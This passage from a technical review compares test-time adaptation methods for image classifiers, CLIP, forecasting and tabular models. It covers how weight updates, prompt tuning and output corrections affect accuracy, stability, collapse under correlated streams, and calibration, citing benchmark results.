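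The form of the loss mattered less. Entropy minimisation worked best of the objectives compared, but training on pseudo-labels and two other losses also helped. Choosing among the copies by highest class probability instead of entropy lowered accuracy by 0.3 points for TPT and 1.6 for TPS. Both measures correlated strongly with accuracy across batches, which probably explains why either can be used to filter the copies.

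### Streams with clustered classes

Correlated streams, in which each class appears mostly in a few stretches, should favour output adjustment, but the experiments described so far did not include them. Huang and colleagues built such streams to test this. In the most extreme version, all images of one class came before the first image of the next.

Most of the methods tested stayed close to CLIP's own accuracy, but did worse as the clustering increased. They didn't use the fact that neighbouring images shared a class. A cache like TDA's stores what classes look like, but not which ones have been common recently.

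StatA and MOON, which predict the labels of a whole batch jointly, improved as the clustering increased, reaching 53.5% and 71.0% respectively in the most extreme stream. MOON shares authors with TTABC, so an independent test would be useful. The gains are plausible, though, because both methods, like LAME, can use the fact that images in a batch share a class. TTABC includes neither LAME nor EM, so it provides little evidence about how well the standard corrections for label shift would work with CLIP.

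### What the extra accuracy costs

Weight updates are usually slower, but they don't always need more memory. TPS took 0.21 seconds per image, which is faster than TPT but slower than most methods without gradients. Its peak memory was 0.94 GiB in the main comparison (the accompanying text gives 1.30), less than OnZeta, TDA or DoTA needed. TPS uses little memory because its gradients don't pass through either encoder. BATCLIP, whose gradients pass through the encoders, took 0.57 seconds per image and needed 8.54 GiB.

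Obtaining the data a method adapts to can take longer than the update itself. DiffTPT, a version of TPT that uses a diffusion model to generate new views of each image, took 21 seconds per image, or nearly 44 hours for all of ImageNet-A. Its average accuracy on natural shifts was 59.1%, below TPT's 59.9%.

### Older image classifiers

The contrast between corruption and label shift is much larger for classifiers trained on one fixed set of classes. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 methods on such classifiers in a benchmark called TTAB. The table gives their error rates.

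| Test data | Unadapted | New batch statistics | Tent | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 44.3% | 27.5% | 21.7% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 82.4% | 72.3% | 61.9% | 83.1% |
| PACS | 39.5% | 27.6% | 22.7% | 31.0% |
| OfficeHome | 39.2% | 39.6% | 37.6% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.8% | 19.0% | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10, severe label shift | 7.8% | 77.8% | 76.3% | 15.9% |

Tent halved the error on CIFAR-10-C, while T3A, which rebuilds the last layer from unchanged features, reduced it by only four points. Tent did better on PACS and T3A did better on OfficeHome, two datasets that require networks to recognise objects in a style missing from their training data, such as drawings. Tent made the network less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

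For the last row, Zhao and colleagues used ordinary CIFAR-10 images in a stream where each batch came mostly from a few classes. Tent increased the error almost tenfold, and recomputing the batch statistics alone caused nearly all of that increase. When most images in a batch share a class, subtracting the batch mean removes some of the evidence for that class. T3A, which keeps the original statistics and leaves the features unchanged, did much less harm but still doubled the error.

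These 2023 results rely on oracle selection. Zhao and colleagues used the true test labels to choose learning rates and numbers of steps, so a deployed version of Tent would usually do worse. Tent's failure under label shift is more striking because it occurred despite these favourable settings. Oracle selection also makes some of the successes hard to interpret. MEMO restarts from the original model for every image, so it shouldn't benefit from the order of the data, yet its error was 38.1% on shuffled CIFAR-10-C and 12.7% when the same kind of data arrived in a correlated order. The likely cause is that the number of steps was chosen for each batch using the labels, which are much more informative for this choice when a batch contains few classes.

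TTAB also tests corruption and label shift together. Zhao and colleagues took a good feature extractor, trained its last layer on data with very uneven class shares, and tested it on corrupted images. When the test data had the same uneven shares, the error was 12.6%, and Tent cut it to 7.0%. When the test data had different uneven shares, the error was 96.5%, and Tent raised it to 98.1%. T3A lowered it to 96.0%, and SHOT, which retrains the feature extractor, had the lowest error at 95.0%.

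In that experiment the last layer was biased towards the wrong classes, and repairing the features couldn't change that. Prior correction is designed for such a bias, though it might estimate the new class proportions poorly from predictions that are nearly all wrong. TTAB includes neither LAME nor any form of prior correction, so it can't show whether they would have helped.

Another of its tests concerns spurious correlations. In Waterbirds, most training photographs show water birds over water and land birds over land, and the test measures performance on the combination of bird and background with the highest error rate. T3A lowered this error from 29.1% to 22.3%, more than any other method, while new batch statistics raised it to 38.1%. One explanation is that the features contain enough information about the bird, but the last layer gives the background too much weight. On ColoredMNIST,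 where colour is a misleading clue to a digit's class, every method had an error above 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

The gain also depends on the starting model. Zhao and colleagues found that networks trained with strong data augmentation improved less from adaptation than networks trained without it, but had the lowest error afterward. A large gain can therefore mean that the original network was weak.

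Covariate shift is the most widely studied setting, as Niu and colleagues note, and Tent does very well on many tests of this kind of shift. Averages over the usual benchmarks can therefore make weight updates look more generally useful than they are.

### Forecasting

Time-series forecasting allows a cleaner comparison between correcting a model's inputs and correcting its outputs. Researchers usually keep the forecaster's weights fixed and train small adapters around it. The setting differs from image tasks because the true values arrive after a delay. If a model forecasts the next four days of temperature, its adapters can learn from the measured errors four days later.

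Suppose a model predicts electricity demand of 100 units below 25°C and 150 above, because people switch on air conditioning at that temperature. Better insulation then moves the threshold to 30°C. At 27°C the forecast is 150 but true demand is 100, while at 32°C forecast and demand are both 150. An adapter that receives only the forecast gets 150 on both days, so it must apply the same correction to both. An adapter on the input can subtract five degrees from the temperature, which makes both forecasts correct.

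Real forecasters show the same advantage, though it is usually small. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares adapting both input and output with adapting the output alone, using three kinds of adapter, five forecasters and six datasets, including weather and exchange rates. In 345 comparisons, adapting both gave the lower mean squared error 268 times and adapting the output alone 59 times, with 18 ties. For a linear forecaster on one set of electricity-transformer data, the TAFAS adapter reduced the error from 0.4695 to 0.4617 when it adapted both. Adapting the output alone reduced the error to 0.4626, nearly 90% of that improvement.

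Adapting the input as well as the output can make a much larger difference. On another transformer dataset, the forecaster PatchTST had an error of 0.4041. FAC, the adapter that Wang, Xu and colleagues propose, reduced it to 0.3530 with both parts and 0.3804 with the output part alone, less than half the improvement. On exchange rates, the output-only version of TAFAS did better with PatchTST and had an error of 0.2763, against 0.3048 for the version with both. An input adapter adds flexibility, but it also has to learn from limited and delayed feedback.

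An output adapter can also do better if it uses more information. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (Deng, Pechenizkiy and Deng, 2026) builds on COSA, which corrects only the forecast. When several variables need similar corrections, as temperature and vapour pressure might, its method, CoRE, lets each variable use the average correction. Over seven forecasters, six datasets and four forecast lengths, CoRE cut mean squared error by 25.8% compared with no adaptation and by 10.6% compared with COSA. Giving COSA the same number of extra trainable values without exchange between variables gained only about 1%.

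Deng and colleagues improved a linear forecaster by 33.3% at a horizon of 336 time steps when their module combined corrections across variables, but by only 19.8% when the same kind of module combined the forecasts themselves. When the module mixes forecasts directly, a bad forecast for one variable can spread to the others, and the true values that would reveal the mistake arrive only later.

These results don't overturn input adapters' advantage, because the two studies used different rules for feedback. Wang, Xu and colleagues let adapters learn only from batches whose entire forecast period had passed, and left COSA out of their main comparison because it would have needed substantial redesign. *Online time series prediction using feature adjustment* (2025) instead adjusts the forecaster's internal features, and *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) generates candidate forecasts by correcting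 the input, the output or both, at several strengths.

### Tables of data

Output adjustment gets some of its best results on tabular data, such as loan applications and medical records. *AdapTable* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence from TableShift, a benchmark of real tables, that changes in class shares are strongly associated with lost accuracy. Its method leaves the classifier unchanged. A separate small network, which needs the average of every column in the training data, first adjusts the confidence of each prediction. The method then estimates the class shares in each batch, applies prior correction, and averages the result with the uncorrected prediction as a safeguard.

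On HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, a small neural network had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 53.2%. AdapTable raised it to 65.8%. Tent lowered it to 51.2% and SAR to 50.0%, which is the score for always predicting the same one of two classes.

LAME also adjusts outputs, but it too ended at 50.0%. On a dataset about voting, it reduced balanced accuracy from 76.5% to 54.6%. This may be because the classes in HELOC overlap almost everywhere in plots of the network's features, whereas in image data examples of one class tend to form a cluster. Two applicants with similar finances may have different outcomes for reasons the table doesn't record, so a neighbour's label is weak evidence. Estimating class shares over a batch doesn't require neighbours to have the same label.

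Output adjustment also works with models that Tent can't update. CatBoost combines many decision trees and has no normalisation layers to train. Over six TableShift datasets, adding AdapTable changed its balanced accuracy as follows:

| Dataset | CatBoost | With AdapTable |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 65.4% | 65.5% |
| Voting | 80.4% | 79.6% |
| Hospital readmission | 63.4% | 65.4% |
| Intensive-care mortality | 81.4% | 82.6% |
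| Childhood lead | 50.0% | 62.8% |
| Diabetes | 65.0% | 74.2% |

The average gain is 4.1 points, nearly all of it from the last two datasets. Part of that gain may come from using balanced accuracy as the measure. On the childhood lead data, CatBoost's score of 50.0% suggests it almost never predicted the rarer class. Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, so lowering the threshold for the rarer class can raise the score even if the class shares haven't changed. AdapTable tends to lower that threshold because it divides predictions by the training shares and starts its running estimate from equal shares. Ordinary accuracy could fall at the same time.

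More recent work on tables hasn't settled on one approach. *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026) turns rows of HELOC and the voting data into images, combines predictions over altered versions of each, and describes this approach as promising. In anomaly detection, EPHAD uses simpler detectors to adjust a model's outputs, while *When Normality Shifts* (2026) updates the model itself using its most confident predictions, treating apparently normal and abnormal rows differently. Gradual change over time may need a different approach. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) points out that many adaptive methods need data from the new population in advance and assume the population changes only once, so its model takes time as an input and adjusts how it represents each feature.

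## Which approach is more stable?

When weight updates carry over from one batch to the next, their errors can carry over too, and in several experiments the adapted model became far less accurate than the original. Output corrections that start afresh with each batch avoid this, though they can still be wrong on a given batch. However, some methods that leave the weights alone also fail badly, and MEMO, which updates every weight but restores the original model after each image, is among the most stable methods.

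### How a model collapses

A model can collapse even if it makes no mistakes at the start. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by the sign of its log-odds for cat, which are 2 for every cat and −1 for every dog. Tent can change only a shift added to all the log-odds, and it takes a gradient step of size 1 on the average entropy of each batch.

If half of each batch is cats, the cats push the shift up by 0.105 and the dogs push it down by 0.098, so it barely moves. Now suppose that the stream contains only cats for ten batches and then only dogs:

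1. Nothing cancels the push from the first batch of cats, so the shift rises by 0.21. It keeps rising in smaller steps and reaches 1.52 after ten batches.
2. When the first dogs arrive, their log-odds are −1 + 1.52 = 0.52. The model gives each dog a 63% probability of being a cat.
3. Tent makes these predictions more confident, which raises the shift again even though the batch contains no cats.
4. The next batch of dogs starts from the higher shift. By the sixth batch, the model gives each dog an 80% probability of being a cat.

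Once the dogs are on the wrong side of the threshold, both classes push the shift in the same direction, so more data can't correct the error. Boudiaf and colleagues illustrate this with a decision boundary that moves away from the class in the current batches until it has passed the other class.

Collapse depends on both the learning rate and the number of consecutive batches of cats. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten batches of cats would raise the shift by only 0.2, and the batches of dogs that follow would lower it again. About sixty batches of cats would still cause a collapse.

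### Why falling entropy can hide falling accuracy

In the example, the average entropy falls from 0.66 on the first batch of dogs to 0.50 on the sixth, while accuracy stays at zero. Without labels, someone monitoring the system would see only that its predictions were becoming more confident. Boudiaf and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real network on a stream sorted by class. Entropy fell at all three learning rates they tried, but accuracy collapsed at two.

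Entropy can still indicate errors. In the CLIP experiments of Huang and colleagues, the correlation between a batch's entropy and its accuracy was −0.93. But training a model to lower its entropy doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, since a model that assigns every image to the same class with certainty has zero entropy. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) compared many runs of EATA, the variant of Tent that skips uncertain images. Runs with lower entropy were more accurate up to a point, but accuracy fell when entropy was lower still.

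Other label-free measures can also give good scores to useless models. A model that always predicts "cat" gets a perfect score for giving the same answer on altered copies of an image. A model that maps every image to nearly the same features would pass a check of whether images with the same predicted class have similar features.

### Tent and LAME with settings fixed before testing

In 2022, Boudiaf and colleagues tested whether settings that work in one situation also work in others. They built 12 validation scenarios from three datasets: ordinary ImageNet, ImageNet with nine kinds of corruption, and an easier corrupted version with 16 broad classes. They used each dataset with its usual class shares and with very uneven ones, each in shuffled and correlated order. They then tuned each method on one scenario at a time and applied the chosen settings to all 12.

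The table gives the change in a ResNet-50's accuracy under Tent, in percentage points, for three of these scenarios.

| Scenario used to choose the settings | Ordinary images, uneven classes, shuffled | Ordinary images, uneven classes, sorted by class | Corrupted images, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, uneven classes, shuffled | +3.0 | −66 | −3.4 |
| Ordinary images, uneven classes, sorted by class | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
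| Corrupted images, shuffled | −0.7 | −40 | +3.9 |

The largest loss in the study, 66 points, came from settings that gained three points on the same kind of data in shuffled order. Settings chosen for the sorted stream never made Tent worse than the unadapted model across the 12 scenarios, but they gained less than one point in nine of them. Tent can therefore be safe, but the safe settings often help very little, and choosing them requires anticipating the most harmful stream.

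Correlation in a stream can help. When Boudiaf and colleagues grouped images in the main corrupted dataset by corruption instead of class, Tent gained up to 20 points. Consecutive images then shared a distortion, so what the model learned from one batch suited the next.

LAME, which adjusts a batch's predictions so that similar images get similar predictions, was much less sensitive to its settings. Across all 144 combinations of tuning and evaluation scenarios, it never lost more than 1.2 points. On streams of ordinary images sorted by class, it gained about 6 to 16 points.

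For the main test, Boudiaf and colleagues gave each method the settings with the best average over the 12 validation scenarios, then kept those settings fixed for seven new scenarios. Four used shuffled data, with ten new corruptions and ImageNetV2 each tested with balanced and uneven classes. The other three used correlated streams, one of ImageNetV2 images sorted by class and two made from videos. LAME gained an average of 6.7 points on the correlated streams, and 15 on the sorted ImageNetV2 images. It didn't help on shuffled data with balanced classes, where it scored about half a point below the unadapted model at worst. The methods that update the network brought no improvement when classes were uneven.

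They also applied the same settings to other networks. The table gives average accuracy over the seven test scenarios, first for three ResNet-50s trained in different ways and then for five architectures.

| Method | Three training procedures | Five architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 51.0% | 56.9% |
| LAME | 55.0% | 60.7% |
| SHOT | 50.2% | 55.0% |
| Tent | 38.4% | 47.7% |

Tent did particularly poorly on a ResNet-50 whose training differed only slightly from that of the network used for tuning. In later work with CLIP, results also depended on the network. Huang and colleagues reported in 2026 that BATCLIP, which updates normalisation layers, left the main CLIP model's accuracy on the Food101 dataset almost unchanged at 85.3%, but lowered the ResNet-50 version's accuracy from 75.4% to 5.6%.

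LAME's average advantage depends on the mix of scenarios. Its gains come mostly from the three of the seven streams that are correlated, so someone who expects shuffled, corrupted images has little reason to use it. Its losses were small across all the scenarios, which is better evidence of stability than an average over good and bad ones.

### How much the settings matter

TTAB, a 2023 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, includes a sweep over five learning rates and one to five gradient steps per batch on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. Tent's accuracy ranged from 73.7% at the best setting to 14.5% at the worst. SHOT's ranged from 74.1% to 9.7%, and its worst result was no better than guessing among ten classes. These ranges compare settings within the sweep, not adapted models with unadapted ones.

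The damage also occurred at lower learning rates. Whether one setting is safe depends on the others. At a rate of 0.005, Tent scored 73.3% with one step per batch but only 33.7% with five. At 0.001, five steps gave its best result.

Choosing when to stop updating the weights is hard even with true labels. Zhao and colleagues used true labels to stop SHOT at the most accurate step for each batch, but what the model had learned on earlier batches then hurt its performance more on later ones, so the best weights for one batch can be a bad starting point for the next.

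Cygert and colleagues examined how well one can choose settings without test labels. For Tent, they ran four learning rates with two momentum values each, then applied different selection rules to the runs. They tried eight further combinations each for EATA and SAR, another variant of Tent, because these methods have more settings. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-C with batches of ten images. The unadapted network scored 17.97% and LAME 17.72%.

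| How the settings were chosen | Tent | EATA | SAR | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test labels (oracle selection) | 31.37% | 35.98% | 31.30% | 25.01% |
| Labels for 100 test images | 30.29% | 32.25% | 30.93% | 23.59% |
| Accuracy on the original data after adapting | 27.98% | 28.87% | 27.14% | 24.17% |
| Accuracy on another corrupted dataset | 31.08% | 14.60% | 28.72% | 23.93% |
| Agreement across altered copies | 29.79% | 23.39% | 31.19% | 24.37% |
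| Lowest entropy | 1.52% | 1.96% | 8.41% | 22.55% |

Choosing the run with the lowest entropy selected a collapsed model for Tent and EATA. This rule is especially poor for them because they minimise entropy themselves. Tent scored 1.52% under it, but Tent does not usually fail on this benchmark. Its median setting scored 28.83%, about 11 points above LAME. Almost any sensible rule made Tent much more accurate than LAME on these data, and LAME's main advantage was that it did not require this choice.

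The lowest-entropy rule is less risky for Tent when batches are larger. On CIFAR-100-C, the unadapted network's accuracy was 53.6%, while Tent with this rule reached 5.3% with batches of ten, 25.9% with 32, 57.9% with 64 and 66.1% with 128. This is probably partly because larger batches contain a better mix of classes and give better estimates of the normalisation statistics.

Cygert and colleagues recommend a rule based on a signal the method does not optimise, such as agreement across altered copies for methods that minimise entropy. The rule usually came within a few points of the oracle, but it was less reliable on longer streams. With settings they had chosen on ImageNet-C, Tent's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C was 59.6% on a single pass but 28.7% when they repeated the stream ten times, a slow collapse that the shorter test had missed. Other settings still reached 60.4% on the longer stream,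 so adaptation remained possible.

Using labels for 100 test images usually brought accuracy within one point of the oracle. Labeling a small sample therefore gives much of the benefit of careful tuning, but it breaks the rule that test-time adaptation uses no labels.

### What happens when prompt updates accumulate

CLIP methods are often more stable than older weight-updating methods because they restore the original parameters after each image. Huang and colleagues ran TPT, the prompt-tuning method, on ImageNet-A without this reset and measured accuracy in windows of 500 images. Accuracy fell from 50.6% in the first window to 41.2%, 17.4%, 10.8% and 8.8% in the next four, and was about 3% by the end. (The paper's text has accuracy falling below 10% within four windows, slightly earlier than its table shows.) With the reset, TPT averaged 52.0%, compared with 47.9% for CLIP alone.

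Changing only four prompt tokens was therefore enough to ruin the classifier. The encoders never changed, and restoring the prompt would have restored the original model. But every class's text vector depends on those tokens, so accumulated errors can affect every prediction.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether accumulation itself was the problem. They used the true labels to select only altered copies that the model classified correctly, but the update still minimised entropy and never used the labels directly. Accuracy stayed between 58.8% and 66.7% in every window, without resets. It remained fairly stable when they replaced a fifth of the correct copies with incorrect ones. When they replaced half, accuracy was 29.4% in the first window and 1.8% in the second.

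Updates can therefore accumulate safely if enough of the evidence is right. A deployed system can't select its evidence this way, and on a dataset where CLIP is wrong about half the time, many copies will be misleading. HisTPT, which stores features from earlier images and uses them to guide its prompt updates, avoided collapse without labels or resets. Its accuracy on this dataset stayed between 44.4% and 51.8%, but its overall score of 47.8% was no better than CLIP's.

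### Can a model with fixed weights fail?

A running record of past predictions, kept outside the network, can create the same feedback loop as a weight update. Suppose a method counts its predictions for each of two classes, starting both counts at one, and multiplies the model's probabilities by these counts. The first image goes to class 1, so the counts become two and one. The model gives the next image a 60% probability of being class 2, but the corrected odds of class 1 are (0.4/0.6) × 2 = 1.33. The method therefore predicts class 1, and the counts become three and one. For an identical third image, the odds of class 1 rise to 2. The method will label every such image as class 1, with more confidence each time, even though the network hasn't changed.

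BCA is a method for CLIP that keeps an external state and updates its class descriptions and class frequencies as images arrive. In tests by Huang and colleagues, its accuracy on corrupted images was 3.93%, compared with 25.51% for CLIP alone. With Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 0.12%, about the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Even when images were only brightened, BCA lowered accuracy from 55.6% to 23.0%. But it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 47.9% to 56.1%, so a test on that dataset alone would have made it look very good.

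Huang and colleagues don't explain the failure. It may come from feedback through the class frequencies, or from BCA's use of the most confident altered copies of each image, which may be unreliable when noise covers the whole image. ZERO, which votes over such copies and keeps no memory, scored 3.8% on Gaussian noise, compared with CLIP's 13.3%. The failure could also come from a fault in this implementation. R-TPT, a version of TPT designed to resist adversarial images, scored only 4.54% on the corrupted images, so the extreme failures in this test weren't confined to fixed-weight methods.

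Memoryless adjustment can also lower accuracy. On corrupted images, ZERO averaged about 2.6 points below CLIP alone. But ZERO takes a new vote from the original model for each image, so a run of noisy images can't lower accuracy on the clear images that follow. BCA's state persists between images, so undoing its adjustments would require clearing that state, even though the weights haven't changed.

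Most of the other memories were much more stable. Huang and colleagues reordered ImageNet-A and Food101 so that the images on which CLIP was least certain came first, which should fill a memory with bad examples. Among TDA, ECALP, DoTA and OnZeta, the largest loss compared with random order was 1.5 points, for ECALP on Food101, where it still outperformed CLIP alone. TDA and DoTA are probably stable partly because what enters their memory depends on the original CLIP model's predictions, not the corrected ones. The counting example lacks this protection, so its error grows.

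Another apparent failure with fixed weights is LAME's 1.07% accuracy on ImageNetV2, which Cygert and colleagues list without explanation. The unadapted network scored 58.72%. This result conflicts with the small losses that Boudiaf and colleagues found on shuffled images from the same dataset. It is also surprisingly low, because even if LAME gave all ten images in a batch the same label, that label would often be right for one of them, so accuracy should be several percent. Some of LAME's scores in the appendix of the Cygert study also seem to have been copied from one dataset to another, so an error in the experiment or table is more likely than a real collapse.

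### Filtering, anchoring and resetting

Defenders of weight updates argue that collapse is a weakness of plain Tent and not of updating weights in general. EATA's first defence is to choose which images the model learns from. If E is the entropy of an image's prediction and E₀ is a threshold, the image gets the weight

exp(E₀ − E) if E is below E₀, and 0 otherwise.

For example, with 1,000 classes and a threshold of 2.76, an image with an entropy of 0.76 gets a weight of 7.4, while an image with an entropy of 3 has no influence. This weighting removes uncertain mistakes but emphasises confident ones. In the earlier cat and dog example, it would give the most weight to the cats that caused the problem.

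EATA's other filter, which skips images whose predictions resemble the running average, would help more there because it would exclude most of a long run of cat images. Niu and colleagues introduced it mainly to save computation, but it also limits how much a single class can change the weights.

The second defence is anchoring, which penalises movement away from the original weights. EATA adds a term proportional to

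Σ_i ω_i (θ_i − θ_i°)²

to the loss, where θ_i° is the original value of weight i and ω_i measures its importance for the original task. This is mainly a response to forgetting. Niu and colleagues found that a model adapted to corrupted images with earlier methods became consistently less accurate on clean ones, which matters if a car drives out of the fog again. They estimate the importance values from a small set of unlabelled images like the training data, so EATA needs slightly more than the model and the test stream.

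In the cat and dog example, the anchor pulls the shift back more strongly the further it moves. With ω = 0.1, the shift would settle at about 0.77 however long the run of cats lasted, and the model would still recognise the first dog. With ω = 0.05, the shift would settle at about 1.20, and the model would misclassify three batches of dogs before the anchor pulled the shift back far enough. A stronger anchor is safer but restricts useful adaptation.

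SAR combines an entropy filter with two other safeguards. It steers the model toward weights where small changes barely affect the loss, so that a single bad update does less damage. It also restores the original model when a running average of the entropy falls too low, because extreme confidence can mean that something has gone wrong. In the example, a threshold of 0.2 on the batch entropy would trigger a reset at the seventh batch of cats, before any dogs arrived. A stream of easy images could also trigger a reset when nothing was wrong.

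The repeated CIFAR-100-C stream of Cygert and colleagues gives a measure of how much these defences help. The unadapted network scored 53.6%.

| Method | Median setting, one pass | Median setting, ten passes | Best setting, ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 54.5% | 13.9% | 60.4% |
| SAR | 57.0% | 40.9% | 54.6% |
| EATA | 60.5% | 52.1% | 62.5% |

With their median settings, EATA and SAR lost far less accuracy than Tent over the longer stream, but both ended below the unadapted model. EATA can also do badly on a single pass. On ImageNet-C, its median setting scored 18.7%, barely above no adaptation and ten points below Tent's median setting. Settings taken from another dataset scored 14.6%. The thresholds and anchor strength are extra settings that users must also choose without labels.

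Resetting on a schedule is simpler. RDumb, a 2023 method, restores the original weights at fixed intervals. This limits how long an error can last, but the right interval still depends on the data stream. When Huang and colleagues reset TPT periodically, longer intervals led to larger losses. Their window-by-window results without resets give a rough estimate of a safe interval, assuming accuracy after each reset would follow the same path as at the start. Resetting every 500 images would give about 51% accuracy, which is better than CLIP alone. Resetting every 1,000 would give about 46%, which is worse, and every 2,000 about 30%.

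MEMO resets the model after every image. On ImageNet-C, it scored only 2.5 points lower with even the lowest-entropy rule than with the oracle, and it stayed at least 4.5 points above the unadapted network under every rule in the earlier table. However, MEMO can't use what it learns from one image on the next, and Cygert and colleagues measured a running time about 38 times as long as Tent's.

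## Which approach gives more trustworthy probabilities?

Neither approach is reliably better. Updating weights by entropy minimisation tends to make a model overconfident, but in one comparison on CLIP, the most overconfident method did not update any weights. Prior correction gives accurate probabilities only if the probabilities it adjusts are accurate to begin with.

### Measuring calibration

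Suppose a two-class model gives its predicted class a 60% probability on each of ten images and gets six right. After adaptation, it gives its predicted class a 95% probability on each image and gets seven right. The model is more accurate, but its probabilities are less trustworthy because they now imply a 5% error rate when the actual rate is 30%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this gap. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted class. It takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class, averaged over images. The Brier score adds up the squared errors of all the class probabilities, counting the true class as 1 and the others as 0, and averages over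 images.

| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| ECE | 0% | 25% |
| Log loss | 0.673 | 0.935 |
| Brier score | 0.480 | 0.545 |

ECE can miss serious problems. A model that answers 50% for every image has an ECE of zero if the two classes are equally common, although its answers are useless. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If a model is always 80% confident but is right on 60% of foggy images and 100% of clear ones, its ECE over an equal mix of the two is zero.

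Log loss and the Brier score are proper losses, meaning their expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. They therefore penalise a model that always predicts 50% when better probabilities are possible. Both depend on how well the model separates the classes as well as on calibration, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

### Why entropy minimisation causes overconfidence

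Suppose a two-class model gives its predicted class the same probability p on a group of images and is right on 70% of them. Its average log loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. Training on labels would therefore stop raising the confidence at 70%. Entropy has the same form but uses the model's own probabilities in place of the true frequencies:

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

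The entropy of a two-class prediction falls as the confidence p rises from 0.5 to 1, so minimising it keeps pushing confidence up, even if accuracy stays at 70%.

In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured Tent's calibration error on a stream of CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. The error rose throughout the stream and roughly tripled by the end, although the type of corruption never changed.

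Adaptation can improve calibration even when it raises confidence. A model that is 80% confident but only 40% accurate on foggy images has a calibration gap of 40 points. If adaptation raises its confidence to 90% and its accuracy to 75%, the gap falls to 15 points. The fair comparison is with the unadapted model on the same images, because that model may already be badly overconfident.

Bayesian methods restrain overconfidence by averaging predictions over several plausible sets of weights instead of relying on one. If three adapted networks give "dog" probabilities of 95%, 90% and 25%, the average is 70%, which reflects their disagreement. Zhou and Levine applied Bayesian reasoning to test-time adaptation in 2021. Their method still minimised entropy but also penalised weights that were implausible given the training data.

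### Why a temperature can stop working

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, chosen before deployment to minimise log loss on labelled hold-out data. For example, a two-class model with log-odds of 3 for its predicted class is 95% confident. If such predictions are right only 75% of the time, the log-odds should be 1.10, so T should be 3/1.10, or about 2.7.

Temperature scaling works well on data like the hold-out set. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that it cut ECE on ordinary CIFAR-100 images from 20.0% to about 3.2%.

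But the right temperature can change after a shift. Suppose the model's log-odds are still 3 in fog, but it is now right only 55% of the time. Dividing by 2.7 still gives 75% confidence, and the temperature would have to be about 15 to lower it to 55%. Updating the weights can also make the old temperature wrong. If Tent raises the log-odds to 6 and accuracy to 80%, the old temperature gives 90% confidence.

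Keeping the weights fixed removes only the second of these problems. Nam and colleagues ran an unadapted model through 15 types of corruption in turn and found that its calibration error fluctuated substantially. The error was about 20% on both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the relation between confidence and accuracy differed markedly between the two groups, so a correction that suited one would not have suited the other.

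Tent's calibration error rose on both right and wrong predictions as the corruption became more severe. For right predictions this error is one minus the average confidence, and for wrong ones it is the average confidence. Tent therefore became less confident when it was right and more confident when it was wrong, which made confidence a worse guide to which predictions were right. A single temperature can lower confidence on all predictions, but it can't raise it on right ones while lowering it on wrong ones.

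### Checking whether a prediction survives a change of style

Nam and colleagues' method, SICL, estimates a separate confidence for each image. It assumes that an image's class depends on its content, not its style, so if small changes in style alter the prediction, it is probably unreliable.

The method works on the features from the network's first layer:

1. It computes the mean and standard deviation of each channel, which it treats as the image's style.
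2. It normalises the features, then restores them with slightly different random means and standard deviations. It does this 20 times.
3. It runs each variant through the rest of the network and records the share that get the original predicted class.
4. It makes another set of variants by adding noise to the normalised features, which distorts the content, and records how often the original class survives.
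5. It multiplies the share from step 3 by one minus the share from step 4.

If 18 of 20 style variants keep the class "dog" and 18 of 20 content variants change it, the confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The last two steps guard against collapse. If a model answers "dog" for everything, all the style variants keep the class, but none of the content variants change it, so the confidence is 1 × 0 = 0.

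SICL uses no labels, training data or gradients, and it doesn't change the predicted class. It can therefore be added to a method that updates weights. The table shows its average ECE over 12 combinations of adaptation methods and networks, both when all the images have the same corruption and when the corruption changes. MC dropout averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, and PseudoCal fits a temperature to artificial examples made by blending images.

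| Calibration method | CIFAR-10-C, one corruption | CIFAR-10-C, changing | CIFAR-100-C, one corruption | CIFAR-100-C, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature fitted before the shift | 21.9% | 18.3% | 13.8% | 44.4% |
| MC dropout | 13.8% | 15.9% | 12.8% | 12.4% |
| PseudoCal | 13.9% | 15.4% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| SICL | 7.7% | 7.1% | 6.8% | 5.5% |

On ImageNet-C, SICL's calibration error was 10.7% with one corruption and 8.4% with changing corruptions, compared with 14.8% and 10.9% for PseudoCal. SICL had the lowest error in 63 of 72 comparisons. A temperature fitted before the shift did especially badly on CIFAR-100-C with changing corruptions. Nam and colleagues don't report the adapted models' uncalibrated ECE, so the table doesn't show whether the old temperature was worse than no calibration.

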